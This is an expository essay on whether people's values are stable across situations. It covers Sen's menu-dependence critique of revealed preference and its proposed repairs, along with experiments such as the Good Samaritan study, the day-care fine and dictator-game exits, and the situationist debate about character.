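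Each reading goes wrong if it is used too often. Someone who dismissed every changeable wish as an error would eventually have no wishes left. Accepting them all would mean treating every passing mood as a considered value, and the guest could never learn from her regret. Treating everything as a means has a less obvious risk. If company matters only because it makes the guest feel connected, a drug that produced the feeling would do just as well, and she could give up her friends.

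Armstrong would choose between the readings by asking what the guest prefers on reflection. If she wishes she were the sort of person who stayed, she has a reason to resist her tiredness at ten o'clock. If she is content to be someone who leaves early and feels a little wistful afterwards, there is nothing to fix. But these meta-preferences may be undecided too. Armstrong says most people have hardly considered such questions, so their views on them will be even more open to random influences than their everyday opinions. The guest might wish at eleven that she were more sociable and be glad in the morning that she isn't. She would then need a further preference about which of those to trust, and she is even less likely to have one.

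### Legitimate and illegitimate changes

Even if people can't avoid having their values shaped by circumstances, they may still be able to object to some of the ways this happens. The AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that people's values are malleable, that they can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence these changes. She concludes that such systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

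Ammann's main argument for malleability is that no one can consider everything in advance. People keep meeting situations they have no attitude about, and forming one adds to their values or refines them. A defender of fixed values could say that the new attitude was latent all along, but Ammann replies that this is true only if the person could not have developed in any other way. A child who hates all violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may come to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace. If experience decides which of these the child comes to value, the child did not already value either.

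To show that some changes in values are legitimate and others aren't, Ammann describes people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks going to concerts and listening closely until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, so the problem in Elsa's case must be how she acquired it. Ammann suggests that the difference is how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or reverse it. Finley is harder to classify. A video service keeps recommending clips about jazz, and after a few weeks he is obsessed. Nobody forced him, but he didn't set out to acquire the taste, and the company designed its recommendations mainly to make money.

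This criterion rules out some changes that people would be glad of. One of Ammann's readers compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might reasonably choose to cross, and approve afterwards, even though they couldn't have turned back. Ammann accepts this drawback. She would not press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful unless people could somehow back out, because she thinks giving up legitimacy risks much worse outcomes. Childhood is also a difficult case for her criterion, because parents shape their children's values long before the children can direct the process, and most people don't think this makes the results illegitimate. She has said she wants to test her account against parenting and education.

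### Which effects of context to respect

A guest who accepts that the situation partly forms her wishes still has to decide which of them to act on, and her friends have to decide which to take seriously. One possible test is whether she would endorse the wish after calm reflection. This gives a sensible answer when she agrees to a fourth drink, but it is less useful when the change affects the person who has to reflect. Elsa may think carefully about jazz and wholeheartedly endorse her love of it. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) discusses a sadder case, in which people in the later stages of dementia may lose touch with things that used to matter to them, and their carers have to choose between their former values and their present outlook. We don't normally consult people's former values, but a patient who can no longer reflect on the change can't endorse or reject it,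 and his earlier self might have been horrified by it. Somebody therefore has to decide whose reflection counts before applying the test.

Another test is whether the feature that changed the answer is relevant to the matter. The host's grief is relevant to whether to stay, but the order in which two people spoke is not. The economist Amartya Sen similarly distinguishes a new description of the same options from a real change in the options. But an irrelevant feature can bring a relevant one to mind. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2014 American survey in which people's opinions on the corporal punishment of children depended on whether they had first answered a question about domestic violence. The order of the questions is no reason to approve or disapprove of smacking, but it may have led people to compare hitting a child with hitting a spouse. People who argue about smacking disagree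 about whether that comparison is fair, so nobody can apply the relevance test here without taking a side.

A third possibility is to respect any effect of context that nobody produced by manipulation. This protects people from cults and from pollsters who choose the question order that suits them. But at the dinner, one host may offer coffee at ten because she wants some herself, and another because she has seen a guest glance at the clock and wants him to stay. In both cases the guest hears the same words, thinks of the same conversation and forms the same wish to stay. The second host may have behaved a little badly, but if the guest enjoys the next hour equally in both cases, it is hard to see why the host's motive should determine whether his wish deserves respect.

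## Can one fixed preference ordering cover every reversal?

Economists often infer people's preferences by recording what they pick from different sets of options and looking for a single ranking that would produce every pick. If values stay fixed and only the facts change, such a ranking should exist. Amartya Sen described sensible people whose choices no ranking seems to fit. Theorists still disagree about whether these people lack fixed preferences or whether economists have misdescribed their options.

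### Choice functions and Property α

A menu is the set of options open to someone on one occasion. A choice function *C* gives, for each menu *S*, the option or options *C*(*S*) that the person would choose. If *C*(*S*) contains two options, the person would accept either. A preference ordering ranks every option against every other and allows ties. It is transitive, so if *x* ranks at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, then *x* ranks at least as high as *z*. Someone chooses by an ordering if they always take whatever ranks highest on the menu.

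Anyone who chooses by a fixed preference ordering satisfies Property α. If they would choose an option from a large menu, they would also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. In symbols, where *C*(*T*) is the set of options they would choose from menu *T*, if *x* is in *C*(*T*) and *S* is a subset of *T* that contains *x*, then *x* is in *C*(*S*). Sen's example was that if the world champion at some game is a Pakistani, he must also be the champion of Pakistan. Economists also call this property Chernoff's condition or contraction consistency.

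The weak axiom of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, also applies to menus that merely overlap. If someone picks *x* from a menu and rejects *y*, they must not pick *y* from any other menu that includes *x*. Property α already guarantees this for a person who would pick exactly one option from every possible menu. If they picked *x* over *y* from one menu and *y* over *x* from another, Property α would require them to pick both *x* and *y* from the menu {*x*, *y*}, which contradicts their picking exactly one.

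When there are ties, a person's choices can satisfy one condition but violate the other. Hudík's *When x Becomes x′* mentions a person who is indifferent between 100g and 101g of sugar, and between 101g and 102g, but prefers 102g to 100g. Offered all three, he would take 101g or 102g and reject 100g. Offered only 100g and 101g, he would take either. Together, these choices violate the weak axiom but satisfy Property α.

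Sen proved that a single preference relation, the same for every menu, can explain all of a person's choices exactly when those choices satisfy Property α and Property γ. Property γ requires that if the person would choose an option from each of two menus, they would also choose it from the two menus combined. The choices of the man buying sugar satisfy both properties, so his preferences don't depend on the menu. But they aren't an ordering, because his ties aren't transitive. A full ordering requires a stronger condition, the congruence axiom, which extends the weak axiom to chains of menus. The cases that made Sen's argument famous violate Property α, so they rule out even a fixed preference relation that isn't an ordering.

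### The apple, the tea and the chair

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

One of his examples is a woman at a dinner table who politely declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. She isn't confused, but her choices violate Property α because she would take a particular apple from the larger menu and refuse the same apple from the smaller one.

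In another example, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. If the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. Sen said that the menu has "epistemic value", because she learns something about her host from the extra option. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957. A diner offered fish or steak orders fish, but switches to steak when the waiter remembers that there are also snails and frogs' legs, because only a good restaurant serves such things and a good restaurant can be trusted with a steak.

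The third example comes from Sen's 1997 article *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. A guest arrives at a garden party and sees which chair is the most comfortable. He would be delighted if the host told him to sit in it, but he won't take it himself. The chairs are the same either way, but he cares who chooses. Similarly, a tired dinner guest may be glad when the host sends her home at nine, though she would never have asked to go.

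The choice of chair depends on who is choosing, the choice of apple on what taking it means, and the choice of tea on what the offer reveals. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish the apple from the tea by whether one can state the person's concern without mentioning the menu. A woman who doesn't want to have tea with a drug user can state that concern without listing what else is on offer. She only learns from the offer of cocaine that this would be tea with a drug user. But nobody can explain what is wrong with taking the last apple without mentioning what else is in the basket.

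The tea example is therefore easy to reconcile with fixed preferences. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) assume that the woman likes tea in a drug-free house best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine least. To use invented numbers, suppose the first three are worth 10, 5 and 0. If she is 80% confident that the house is drug-free, going to tea has an expected value of 8, which is more than staying at home, so she goes. Once she hears about the cocaine, going is worth 0, so she stays at home. She has new information but ranks the outcomes as before, like a guest who sees the host yawn.

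The kind of dependence in the apple case also occurs outside manners. Luce and Raiffa also imagined an arbitrator who considers how far each party falls short of the most they could have got. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people are dividing 10 units and either could get anything from 0 to 10. The arbitrator gives them 5 each. Then the arbitrator learns that the first person can't receive more than 5. An even split would give the first person the maximum and leave the second 5 short of theirs, so the arbitrator gives the first person 4 and the second 6. The even split was available both times, but the arbitrator chose it only from the larger menu.

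### A guest who will not take the earliest lift

Suppose the host's daughter drives guests to the station at nine and again when the party ends. One guest would like to go at nine, but she never takes the earliest lift on offer because it would look as if she had been waiting to escape. She stays to the end. At another party with the same people, the daughter also makes a trip at eight, and the guest leaves at nine.

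Her choices are:

*C*({nine, end}) = {end}

*C*({eight, nine, end}) = {nine}

She chooses nine from the larger menu. The smaller menu is part of the larger one and also contains nine, so Property α requires her to choose nine there too, but she chooses the end. No fixed scores for the three times could produce both choices, because her choice from the smaller menu requires the end to score higher than nine, and her choice from the larger menu requires the reverse.

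If somebody had taken the eight o'clock lift, the fixed-weight model could explain the change, because the guest would no longer be the first to go and the host might mind less. But if nobody takes it, the same people are in the room at nine o'clock on both evenings, and she would be the first to leave on either. The only difference is that on one evening she could have left earlier.

### Describing the options more fully

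The usual reply is that leaving at nine is not the same option at the two parties, because at the first it means taking the earliest lift and at the second it means letting an earlier one go. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, makes this reply to Sen about someone who always picks the next-to-largest slice of cake. Offered two slices, this person takes the smaller, but when a still larger slice arrives, they take the one they had refused. Neumann argues that these choices look inconsistent only because the description leaves out a feature that matters to the choice.

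Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, treat this as one use of a general strategy for defending the axioms of decision theory against counterexamples. The strategy needs a limit on which differences count, because any two occasions differ in countless ways. Hudík points out that nobody makes two choices at exactly the same moment, so if time counted, every option would be unique.

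Neumann limits a description to the non-normative features the person needs to apply their rule. "The earliest of the available lifts" is acceptable, but "the rude lift" is not, because it builds the norm into the option. Hudík instead proposes a psychological limit, under which two options are the same for a person if they match in every characteristic the person pays attention to. Butter may be the same just before and just after its expiry date, but most shoppers treat the two as different. Hudík also allows social appropriateness to be one of these characteristics, so he would accept "the rude lift" as a description.

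The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between staying at home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular unless staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. For Broome, that depends on whether it is rational for Maurice to care about this kind of cowardice.

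These limits can give different results. For example, a guest might refuse every lift in an odd-numbered place on the timetable. A lift's place is a non-normative feature that she pays attention to, so Neumann and Hudík would apparently let her count the lifts as different options. Broome would do so only if it were rational to care whether the place is odd. His limit excludes more, but applying it requires judging what is worth caring about, which economists had hoped to avoid by testing for consistency alone.

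### When every choice passes the test

Sen thought that redescribing options every time the menu changed would defeat the purpose of the axioms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show why. Suppose each option's description includes the whole menu, so that the guest chooses between "nine from {nine, end}" and "end from {nine, end}" at one party, and among three other options at the next. Different menus then have no options in common. Property α compares what someone does with the same option on two menus, so nobody can violate it. Nobody can violate the weak axiom or the congruence axiom either.

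One fixed ordering can always cover every reversal a guest makes if we write it after seeing her choices. We could do this even for a guest who chose her lift home by rolling dice, but we couldn't use the ordering to predict what she would choose from a new set of options. We therefore learn nothing about a guest from the fact that such an ordering exists.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoid this by redescribing less. They count choosing *x* from menu *A* and choosing *x* from menu *B* as different options only if the two choices differ in some feature relevant to the person's concerns. Useful descriptions lie between the ordinary theory, which treats all such pairs as the same, and the empty one, which treats them all as different.

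The relevant features are descriptive. In one of their examples, it is rude to take the only pear in the bowl, and just as rude to take a pear when the hostess has said she bought the pears but grew the apples herself. They would still treat these as different options because the acts are rude for different reasons. So two choices can be distinguishable even if they violate norms to the same degree, though indistinguishable choices must do so.

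### Treating a norm as a limit on the menu

Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are and remove the forbidden ones from the menu. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from it. In the last-apple example, the only pair is the apple and the menu on which it is the only thing to take. A choice is norm-conditionally rational if it ranks at least as high as every other permitted option on the menu, wherever the forbidden options rank. If the norm forbids nothing, this is the ordinary theory of rational choice.

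Both repairs work for the guest and the lifts.

| Lifts on offer | Options after redescription | Options the norm permits | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine, end | Nine as the earliest lift; end | End | End |
| Eight, nine, end | Eight as the earliest lift; nine as a later lift; end | Nine; end | Nine |

If we redescribe the options, she prefers leaving at nine to staying until the end when an earlier lift is available, but she prefers staying until the end to taking whichever lift is earliest. If we explain her choices by the norm instead, she prefers leaving at nine to staying until the end, which fits her own account that she would have liked to go at nine on both evenings.

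Both accounts also predict that she would choose nine if the lifts were at seven, nine and the end, because nine would again be a later lift and the norm would again permit only nine and the end. If she stayed to the end instead, neither ranking would fit her.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that Bossert and Suzumura assume people never break the norm. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango at a party but would leave the last pear. Redescription can represent this by ranking the last mango above the other fruit and the last pear below it, but a list of forbidden options can't. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also find it unnatural to say that a norm forbids the arbitrator from keeping the even split, since an arbitrator weighs more than disappointment.

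A further difficulty is that Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of forbidden pairs, provided that every menu keeps at least one permitted option. A theorist could therefore forbid every option the person didn't choose and suppose that the person is indifferent between all options. This would fit any behaviour, including the guest's with the dice. Bossert and Suzumura don't recommend such lists, but their formal conditions don't exclude them. As with deeper values, the norm needs independent evidence, such as how people react when somebody takes the first lift.

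Earlier repairs fitted single examples more closely but failed on others. Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner proposed in 1996 that some people never take their top-ranked option unless it is tied for first. Bossert and Suzumura object that a guest who prefers apples, offered a basket with one apple and one orange, would have to take the orange even if everyone else at the table wanted the orange. Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu later allowed people to refuse every option. In their example, which comes from Sen, someone reads the government's newspaper when many newspapers are available but boycotts it after the government bans its rivals.

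### Whether the repairs answer Sen

Bossert and Suzumura think their theory allows a "peaceful co-existence" between Sen's criticism and the older theory of rational choice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues disagree, and they say their own version doesn't allow it either. To redescribe the guest's options, a theorist must already know that she cares about not taking the earliest lift. A theorist who thought she cared only about when she got home would have no reason to distinguish the two nine o'clock departures and would conclude that she was inconsistent. So the repairs rely on the outside information that Sen said was necessary.

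This is a good argument, and it applies to both testing a theory and judging someone's rationality. When a person violates Property α, either the theorist's description leaves out something the person cares about, or the person chooses inconsistently given their concerns, or both. The choices alone don't show which. Since people could have indefinitely many concerns, Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that an observer can never be certain that someone is being incoherent. They also reject the assumption that every apparent inconsistency must reflect a hidden concern. An observer can say only that the person is incoherent if the description of the options is correct and complete.

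Sen claimed that no formal condition of consistency is compelling without exception, and that such a condition is compelling only given certain assumptions about preference. *Le comportement et le concept de choix* (2013) argues that a close look at his puzzling choices casts doubt on the first claim but strengthens the second. These conclusions are compatible because, if someone chooses by a fixed ordering of the options as described, Property α follows without exception. We can't tell whether they choose that way by observing their choices unless we also have a view of what they care about.

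### Menu dependence and framing

Sen insisted that menu dependence is different from framing, which would separate the guest with the lifts from the people who answered survey questions differently depending on the order. In framing, a person's choice changes when the same options are described differently, whereas in menu dependence the options themselves change. Suppose that two of six guests have left. A third may feel free to leave if the host says "two of us have gone already", but may stay if the host says "four of us are still here". Only the wording differs. When the daughter adds a trip at eight, the guest has an option she didn't have before.

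Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, offer a theory that covers both. They suppose that a person attends to only some properties of the options and chooses the option whose properties they like best. Context can then affect a choice in two ways. It can change which properties the person attends to, as in framing. Or the person can attend in every context to a property that involves the context, such as whether an option conforms to a local norm. According to Dietrich and List, classical choice theory allows for neither.

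In these terms, the host's wording makes a guest think about the departures or about the remaining company. The guest with the lifts considers whether a lift is the earliest on both evenings, but the nine o'clock lift is the earliest on only one of them. Her concern is constant and she can state it, which is a clearer reason to treat the two cases differently than simply calling one of them a bias.

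The distinction isn't always this clear. Hudík applies his method to people who prefer a chocolate bar to a mug when they own neither, but keep the mug once it is theirs. He treats ownership as another characteristic they attend to, just as he treats the appropriateness of taking the last apple. Their choices then fit a single ranking, although many psychologists regard this effect as a mistake. Wording can also carry information. A host who says that four guests are still here may be hinting that they should stay. If so, a guest who hears this has learned something and isn't merely responding to a frame. Whether such an effect is a mistake may depend on the person's meta-preferences.

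### What stays the same

If the guest ranked departure times alone, she would always prefer leaving at nine to staying until the end, or always the reverse, whatever other lifts were available. Sen's examples show that reasonable people often lack this stability, and his critics mostly accept this when they redescribe the options or shorten the menu.

The critics can offer a stable rule, such as "Take the nine o'clock lift unless it is the earliest one", provided that it also predicts what she does at the next party.

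Sen is more concerned with the reason for the guest's choices, which is that she doesn't want to seem eager to leave. If everyone at these parties began to treat the first lift as a convenience for people with young children, she might take it without caring any less about how she seemed to the host. Someone who knew only her rule would expect her to let it go. To predict that she would take it, they would need to know why she had avoided it, which they could not have learned from her earlier choices of lift.

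## What experiments show about values and conduct across situations

The guest who never takes the earliest lift can say why, but someone who only watched her leave would have to guess. Experimenters are better placed than that observer because they can change one feature of a situation, keep the rest the same and see whether people behave differently. In several well-known experiments, a small change greatly affected whether people helped a stranger, collected their children on time or shared money. The change may have altered people's values, but it may instead have altered the facts they had or the norm they thought applied, or kept them from acting on a value they still held.

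### Hurry and the man in the doorway

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk in one building and then walked to another to record it. Some would speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim after a priest and a Levite have passed him by. The others would speak about careers for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were already late, some that they should go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, they all passed an accomplice of the experimenters, who sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, coughing and groaning.

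Five of the 8 students with time to spare helped (63%), as did 10 of the 22 who were told to go straight over (45%) and 1 of the 10 who were late (10%). Hurry had a statistically significant effect, but its size is very uncertain, since one more helper among the late students would have doubled their rate.

In the study, 53% of the students whose topic was the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 29% of the others. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance in a sample of 40. But the study was also too small to show that the topic had no effect, although people often cite it as evidence that thinking about the Good Samaritan makes no difference.

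Darley and Batson doubted that the students who walked past were callous. Almost all of them said afterwards that the man might have needed help, but some said they hadn't realized this at the time. These students may have valued helping as much as anyone and failed to see that the situation called for it. Others arrived looking anxious and had apparently decided not to stop. They were hurrying because the experimenter was depending on them, so they had to choose between helping the experimenter and helping the man in the doorway. Being late gave them a stronger reason to keep going. Neither explanation requires the students' values to have changed.

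Each student took the walk only once, so the experiment didn't observe how the same student acted with more or less time. But if the groups were otherwise alike, and hurry never makes anyone more helpful, the results imply that roughly 10% of the students would help even when late, 37% wouldn't help even with time to spare, and whether the other 53% helped would depend on how hurried they were. Hurry doesn't explain the difference between the first two groups.

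None of the religious attitudes Darley and Batson measured predicted which students would help, but some predicted how they helped. Students who saw religion as a continuing search for meaning tended to offer tentative help and accept the man's assurance that he was all right. The more orthodox were more likely to insist on taking him for coffee or telling him about Christ, and some wouldn't leave until he had asked them to several times. Darley and Batson suggested that people decide very quickly whether to stop, so the situation has more influence, whereas deciding how to help takes long enough for personality to play a part. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the 16 students who helped, and Darley and Batson thought of it after seeing the results.

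### A coin in the phone booth

In 1972 the psychologists Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported an even larger effect from a smaller change. They left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers to find. As each caller left the booth, a woman nearby dropped a folder of papers. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick up the papers, but only 1 of the 25 others did. Isen and Levin concluded that finding the coin had put people in a good mood, which made them more helpful.

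Later research casts doubt on the size of this effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* mentions problems in replicating the study but adds that many other studies of mood and helping have found a similar pattern. A follow-up by Levin and Isen in 1975 tested whether people who found a dime were more likely to post a stranger's lost letter. FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the follow-up. In that attempt, by Weyant and Clark in 1976, people who found a dime posted the letter no more often than people who didn't. This counts against the idea that a small piece of luck makes people helpful, but it doesn't directly test the result with the dropped papers.

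If the original effect is real, it is harder to explain than the effect of hurry. A student who is late has a reason to keep walking, but not finding a dime gives a caller no reason to leave a woman to gather her papers alone. The dime didn't change what the woman needed or what manners required. It is also hard to believe that finding a dime made callers value helpfulness for just a few hours. Most likely, the callers without a dime cared about helping people to some extent but didn't act on it, perhaps because they were preoccupied and paid the papers little attention. Isen and Levin didn't measure what the callers noticed, so this is a guess.

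### A fine for late parents

At day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. When they were late, a teacher had to wait with the child. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late collections at ten centres for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random fined parents 10 shekels (then about $2.70) per child for being ten minutes or more late. These centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week without explaining why. The other four never had a fine.

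| Average late collections per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine from week 5 to week 16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late collections doubled during the fine and stayed high after the centres dropped it. The effect appeared at all six centres, which makes it more convincing than an average alone. Most parents were still on time, however. A centre with a fine had about 34 children, and so about 170 collections in a five-day week, and the share of late collections rose from roughly 5% to 10%.

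One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that the fine gave parents new information. Their contract gave the closing time but no penalty for missing it, and parents may have worried that the centre would do something drastic, such as expelling the child, if they were late too often. Parents could infer from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. They still believed this after the centre dropped the fine, so they had no reason to go back to their old habits. On this account, the parents' values and the norms stayed the same, and only their beliefs about the owner changed.

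The other explanation is that the fine changed which norm applied. Parents may have seen the teacher's staying late as a favour, which people are supposed to accept with restraint. Once there was a charge, it looked like a service, which people are free to buy as often as they like. This explains why lateness rose but not why it stayed high after the fine ended, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a third norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They admit that using three norms to explain three facts is unattractive and that the norms would need independent evidence.

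Some support comes from another of their experiments, in which people received 60 shekels for taking part and then answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. The offer of a tiny payment may have led people to treat the test as a poorly paid job instead of a task they felt obliged to do well. Fear of expulsion can't explain this result, but the setting is different, and parents may not have thought the same way.

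Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data can't rule out either explanation. To test between them, a centre could introduce the same fine while announcing that it would still expel children whose parents were often late. If lateness rose anyway, that would be evidence against the information explanation. A French city that later fined parents for late collection kept expulsion as a last resort, and lateness there did not rise as it had in Haifa. But any of three other features of the French policy could explain the difference. The city had involved parents in planning the fine, explained it by the trouble that delays caused the staff, and made it proportional to the length of the delay and the parents' income.

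Parents' values may also have changed, so that after paying for the extra time for twelve weeks they cared less about the teacher's afternoon. Nobody asked the parents what they thought about being late, and the records only count late arrivals. But the information explanation doesn't require a change in values, since a parent who used to be punctual only for fear of expulsion may never have cared much about the teacher's afternoon.

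### Paying to leave before anyone knows

Economists study generosity with the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides how to split some money with a stranger, who has to accept the split. Dictators typically give away 20 to 30% of the money, even though the stranger doesn't know who they are and can't retaliate. Many researchers have concluded that dictators care about the stranger's welfare or about equality.

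Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested this with a second choice. Forty dictators first decided how to divide $10, giving away $2.40 on average. Before the other person heard anything about the game, the experimenters offered each dictator $9 to call it off. The other person would then get nothing and never find out there had been anything to share. Eleven of the 40 took the offer. Someone who cared only about how much each person gets would have turned it down, because a selfish dictator could have kept all $10 and a generous one could have kept $9 and given $1 away.

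A second study tested whether dictators left because of what the other person would think. The experimenters repeated the original game with 21 dictators, and 9 took the $9 and left. With 24 more dictators, they never told the other person about the game, so any gift arrived as an unexplained extra payment for earlier tasks. Only 1 took the $9. These dictators faced the same choice about money, and leaving would have relieved them of the decision just as well, but the other person had no expectations to disappoint.

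Dana and colleagues suggest a simple formula for such people. Let *X* be the money to be divided, *m* the amount the dictator gives, and *μ* the amount she thinks the other person expects. Her utility is

*U* = *X* − *m* − *α*|*μ* − *m*|,

where *α* measures how much she minds departing from those expectations. Suppose that she thinks the other person expects $5. If she leaves with $9, the other person expects nothing, so her utility is 9.

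| *α* | Keep all $10 | Give $5 | Leave with $9 | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 5 | 9 | Keeps everything and stays in the game |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 9 | Keeps everything at first, then leaves |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 | Gives half at first, then leaves |

The dictator in the last row gives away half the money in one situation and pays a dollar to avoid giving anything in the next, though *α* hasn't changed. The fact that changes is whether the other person will know about the game. This is the clearest case among these experiments of a stable value producing opposite conduct, and it supports Bicchieri's view that people often conform because they believe others expect it of them. An observer who saw only the first decision could easily conclude, wrongly, that this dictator cared about equality.

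The formula can't describe everyone, because it implies that any dictator who gives more than $1 to meet expectations would rather leave. In the two ordinary versions of the game, 43 people offered something and only 17 of them left. Some of the other 26 probably wanted the stranger to have the money, as Dana and colleagues acknowledge.

They compare leaving the game to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. In an earlier experiment they describe, a man with an African American accent phoned white Americans, pretended to have used his last dime on a wrong number, and asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could. Similarly, a guest who would stay until midnight at a small dinner may leave a party of sixty at nine without saying goodbye. He may stay longer at the dinner because the host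 would see him leave, not because he values the host's company more there.

### What stays the same

Other researchers have looked for stability by asking people directly what they value. Schwartz arranges his ten kinds of value, described earlier, in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence (caring for the people close to one) and universalism (caring for everyone), tend to support the same actions, while values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and power, tend to conflict. People who rate one value highly usually rate those opposite it lower. Researchers have found roughly this pattern in dozens of countries.

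Countries also agree surprisingly well on which values matter most. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported that benevolence, universalism and self-direction typically ranked at the top, and power, tradition and stimulation near the bottom. Individuals' priorities are fairly steady too. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), Milfont, Milojev and Sibley followed New Zealand adults for three years and found that people who cared more than others about a value at the beginning generally still did at the end.

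These findings make it unlikely that people invent their values each time someone asks. But value questionnaires measure what matters to people in general, without describing a situation. Someone could give benevolence the same high rating every year and still walk past a man in a doorway whenever they were late. The agreement between countries is even weaker evidence about how individuals act across situations, because it compares national averages.

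In a 2018 study, Ewa Skimina, Jan Cieciuch, Schwartz and colleagues prompted people several times a day to report what they were doing and which values mattered to them as they did it. The values people reported varied from moment to moment but formed much the same circle as their general values, so the relations among values seem to hold in daily life. However, the study relied on self-reports, and someone who has just helped a colleague may report benevolence when the real motive was fear of seeming unhelpful, as with many of the players in the dictator game.

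The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda looked for stable patterns in how a person's conduct varies between situations. Mischel had pointed out in 1968 that measures of people's behaviour in two different situations rarely correlate above about 0.3. He, Shoda and Jack Wright later had observers at a six-week summer camp record how each child reacted to particular situations, including teasing by another child and a warning from an adult. Two children could be equally aggressive on average even though one lashed out when teased and the other when warned. Each child tended to show the same pattern from one set of occasions to another, most clearly for verbal aggression.

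Mischel and Shoda call these patterns "if... then..." profiles. They resemble the stable rule *f*, but they describe conduct rather than verdicts. One guest may regularly leave colleagues' dinners early and stay late with friends, while another does the reverse because she wants to impress her colleagues. They could leave at the same time on average, and a researcher who recorded only the averages would miss what is most distinctive about each of them. But a profile doesn't show why a person behaves that way. The child who lashes out when teased may value respect, or may have learned at home that teasing comes before a beating.

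William Fleeson found stability in the averages as well. In studies published in 2001, he had people report several times a day, for two or three weeks, how talkative, organised or friendly they were being. The typical person showed nearly every level of every trait, so even quiet people were sometimes very talkative. Yet each person's average hardly changed from one part of the study to another. Some people varied more than others, and this difference was also fairly stable. Fleeson therefore describes a trait as a distribution of behaviour, with an average and a spread.

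Mischel's low correlations and Fleeson's stable averages are compatible. If the correlation between people's behaviour on two single occasions is *r*, the correlation between averages over two sets of *k* occasions is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

provided that all the occasions are equally good samples of how the person behaves. With *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 20, this comes to 4 / 4.8, or about 0.83. Knowing whether a guest left early last Friday is then a poor guide to next Friday, but knowing how often he left early from twenty dinners is a good guide to the next twenty. It still wouldn't tell the host whether he will stay for her dessert.

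### Whether people have robust characters

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used experiments like those on hurry and the dime to criticise traditional ideas about character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* lists three claims of the traditional view, which it calls robustness, stability and integrity. Roughly, a compassionate person will act compassionately in many different situations, remain compassionate over time, and probably have other virtues too. Harman and Doris mainly dispute robustness. Doris's *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998) opens with someone leaving a phone booth. He argues that if compassion were robust and common, a dime shouldn't make much difference to whether people help. Since it apparently makes an enormous difference, he infers that few people have robust compassion.

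Neither philosopher denies that people differ in lasting ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, which Doris co-wrote, quotes Harman's 2009 statement that social psychology doesn't show that there are no character traits. Doris accepts narrow traits, such as being brave when sailing in rough weather with friends. The aggression a child at the summer camp showed when teased is also a narrow trait. A host can rely on a narrow trait if she knows which situations bring it out, but she would learn less than she might think from hearing that someone is "a considerate person".

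Some defenders of virtue reply that changing one's conduct to suit the situation can be good judgement. A courageous person sometimes fights and sometimes runs away. The late seminarians may have weighed a possible emergency against a promise to be punctual, and the eight variants of the dinner would be a poor test of considerateness if they required the same behaviour every time. *Moral Psychology* replies that students who didn't notice the man's need can't have weighed it, and that no good judgement would give weight to a dime. Both points seem right, though the second depends on how strong the evidence about dimes is.

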